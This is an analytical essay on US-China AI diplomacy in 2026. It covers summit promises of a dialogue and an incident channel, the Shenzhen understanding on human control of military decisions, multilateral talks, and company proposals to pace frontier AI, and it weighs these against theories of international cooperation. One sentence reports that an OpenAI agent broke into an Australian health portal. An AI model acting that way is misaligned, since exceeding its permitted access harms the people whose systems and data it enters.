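In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said Washington wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Comparing methods would go a little further than exchanging views, but it would not oblige either side to test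 a model or hold back one that failed.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that no significant military operation should go ahead on the decision of an AI system alone. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding was not in any written statement released after the talks. In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls more generally for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that the technology always remains under human control, but does not mention military decisions. The statement that the two presidents issued with Vladimir Putin that day, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI.

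The accounts of the three summits overlap less than the headlines suggested.

| Summit | Promise | American account | Chinese account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, May | Hold a government dialogue on AI | Not in the fact sheet | Yes |
| Washington, September | Establish the dialogue and an incident channel | Yes | Yes |
| Washington, September | Use the term "super intelligence" | Yes | Not in the list |
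| Shenzhen, November | Keep humans involved in major military decisions | Yes, in an interview | Only that AI should stay under human control |

Only the September promises of a dialogue and a channel appear in both governments' published lists. The Shenzhen understanding may still be real, because in May, too, only one government mentioned the promise at first, and the other later acted on it.

If both sides do accept it, the Shenzhen understanding is wider than the Lima one, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or someone would have to confirm each strike. An officer who approved several hundred targets in a few minutes would satisfy the first reading without exercising much judgment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research organisation, similarly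 told VOA that unless governments specify which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

### Whether the channel works

By 6 December neither government had announced whether the incident channel was operating, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*. It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate session. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the phrase to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen, and the Chinese readout of that meeting mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. Governments may set up such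 a channel without announcing it, but it is useful only if the officials at each end know what it is for, and nothing published so far shows that they do.

On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, also called for a hotline between the West and China for serious AI incidents. She was concerned that a government might mistake a technical fault for an attack. She proposed a system for reporting incidents and joint work on assessing how safe AI systems are.

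Experience with earlier channels suggests that regular contact matters more than communications equipment. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren use as their model the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude that such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical out of them. The AI dialogue has a broad subject, "risks and benefits", and the only date published for it was November 2026. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) say in the full title of *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking", which is roughly what Keohane meant by the networks that sustain a regime.

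Trump and Xi were expected to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Anything new on AI was more likely to come from the two presidents than from the G20, a group of large economies that was unlikely to add much itself. According to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, Washington had already cut back the summit's agenda by July, and sources described the event as a backdrop for a meeting between the two. The United States also asked the group not to govern AI.

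### Talks among other states

The United Nations has focused on gathering and sharing information. In August 2025, General Assembly Resolution 79/325 created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research without prescribing policy, and the dialogue lets governments compare approaches. Neither can restrict what a country builds. They could still make later agreements easier if governments came to trust the panel's account of the dangers, since states that disagree about the size of a risk may also disagree about what they would gain from an agreement.

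Dozens of governments negotiated the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a binding treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it. The treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how powerful AI systems may become.

After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva also agreed on 21 November to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

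Britain has proposed a broader agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement published by his office on 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks could become rules that a state could be seen to break. The compact is still a proposal, and Britain would have to win over an American government that opposes global governance of AI.

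### Pressure from companies and their staff

Some of the strongest calls for restraint came from the companies that would have to accept it. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Two months later the heads of the leading laboratories backed a slowdown, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that regulation would require the United States and China to cooperate.

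Neither government welcomed this at first. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump called the fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering to help the United States. Grieco would expect rivals to react this way, each suspecting that the other would benefit. The tone had softened by the time the two presidents met in Washington, but their agreement there contained nothing about pace.

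By November the companies' proposals were more specific. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called for a law letting the American government block risky training, and for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise it only when safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. Rival governments will find it even harder to agree on a measure than these two American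 laboratories do.

The Trump administration preferred a voluntary accord with the companies. On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of the year each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The accord binds nobody abroad, but it could indirectly help the incident channel by making Washington aware of more incidents that it can warn Beijing about.

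### How the theories fare

Below are verdicts on four predictions, based on what governments had done by early December 2026. The third prediction has two parts, and the verdicts on them differ.

| Prediction | Verdict | Deciding fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A dominant state imposes rules | Contradicted so far | The United States, far ahead in chips, opposed international rules |
| Information-sharing comes first | Supported | The first results both sides published were a dialogue and an incident channel |
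| Rivals accept only cheap commitments | Supported | No promise required either side to give up any AI work |
| Rivals accept only easily observed commitments | Contradicted, if China accepts the Shenzhen understanding | Outsiders cannot check who took a military decision |
| Crises speed agreement | Undecided | The dialogue came before the best-known incidents of 2026, the channel after them |

The first verdict depends on chips being the resource that matters most. If models matter more, the American lead is short, and the theory would not predict strong rules. A defender of the theory could also point to the 1920s, when the United States could have led but was unwilling to. Even so, the record fits poorly with the idea that power naturally produces rules. The United States has used its influence mostly to prevent them, as in its request to the G20. China, the weaker power, formed AI partnerships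 with 28 countries in July, according to Asia Times (2026). Washington has not clearly settled even the vocabulary, since Chinese statements still say "AI".

Keohane's theory explains this better, since it would predict Bessent's stated purpose of preventing misunderstanding. It also fits the two governments' choice to start with information rather than standards or a narrow ban. They followed the same order in 2024, when they held the Geneva talks six months before reaching the understanding in Lima. Specialists had recommended this order too. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that red lines could enter the dialogue only after gradual confidence-building, and that talks on export controls should proceed separately. But this supports only the first step of the theory. Keohane also expects information to make further bargains possible, and the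 governments have not yet tried one. The Geneva channel is a warning, because it lapsed before it could build the working relationships that he thought made regimes last.

The third prediction comes from the work on monitoring and on shallow treaties. Governments could meet the commitments easily. A government that sends a warning can decide how much to reveal, and talking about testing methods does not slow anyone down. But Vaynman and Volpe would expect governments to avoid promising human control of military decisions, because an outsider can hardly see whether a person or a program chose a target. Perhaps the two presidents could make that promise because they did not write it down. When a promise is easy to keep and nobody will be held to it, neither side has much reason to insist on checking. A better version of the prediction would therefore be that rivals need to be able to observe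 compliance only when the other side's cheating would hurt them.

Trump and Xi agreed to talk in May, a month before an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian health portal, so the breach cannot explain that decision. The United States proposed an alert system in September, after the breach and other cases had become public, and these incidents may well explain why the dialogue came to include a channel. They were small compared with the crises Krasner had in mind, which were a famine, a depression and a world war. Testing his argument would require an accident that changed what powerful groups wanted, and nothing in 2026 did that.

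The absence of limits on development is the most important fact in the record, but it does little to show which theory is right. Governments might have refused limits because they could not detect cheating, feared each other's gains, were holding out for better terms, or preferred to race. On 20 November, Trump said that the two countries could build safeguards together, but also that "whoever wins SI wins", as quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). His explanation fits both the fear of the other side's gains and the preference for racing. A leader who believes that the winner of SI wins is unlikely to give up the chance of winning just to get better information.

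### Summit diplomacy, trade and one year of evidence

The whole sequence has simpler explanations. Presidents who plan to meet four times in a year need something to announce each time, and a dialogue on AI is easy to announce. If summits were the cause, one would expect little to happen on AI at working level. The AI channel has no public record since September comparable to those on trade and military matters. The new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and naval officers met in Shanghai later that month, as described in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The military talks also point to a general improvement in relations,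 in which AI may have been one subject among many.

Trade bargaining may also explain the cooperation on AI, which might have been a small concession in a larger deal. The AI talks in New York took place within trade consultations, and the American official in charge of the channel runs the Treasury. The same summit brought a two-month extension of the trade truce and a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. But the new American licensing rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the talks went ahead anyway. Both governments seem able to keep their dispute over chips separate from their talks about accidents. The truce runs out on 10 January 2027, and if the channel were part of a trade deal, it would be at risk whenever that deal broke down.

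The events of 2026 are weak evidence for choosing between Keohane's theory and summit diplomacy, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an observer thought the two explanations equally likely at the start of the year. Suppose also that a year with talks and a channel but no limits had an 80 per cent chance of occurring if Keohane's theory was right, and a 60 per cent chance if summit diplomacy was. The observer should then raise the probability of Keohane's theory from 50 per cent to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57 per cent. The true chances could easily be closer together, which would make the increase smaller. The verdicts also aren't independent, since they rest on the same few meetings between the same two governments.

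Much may depend on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that relations would be fine "as long as you and I are in charge". The Geneva channel ended with a change of president, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. If officials are still using the new channel after that, summit diplomacy will be a much weaker explanation for it than it is now.
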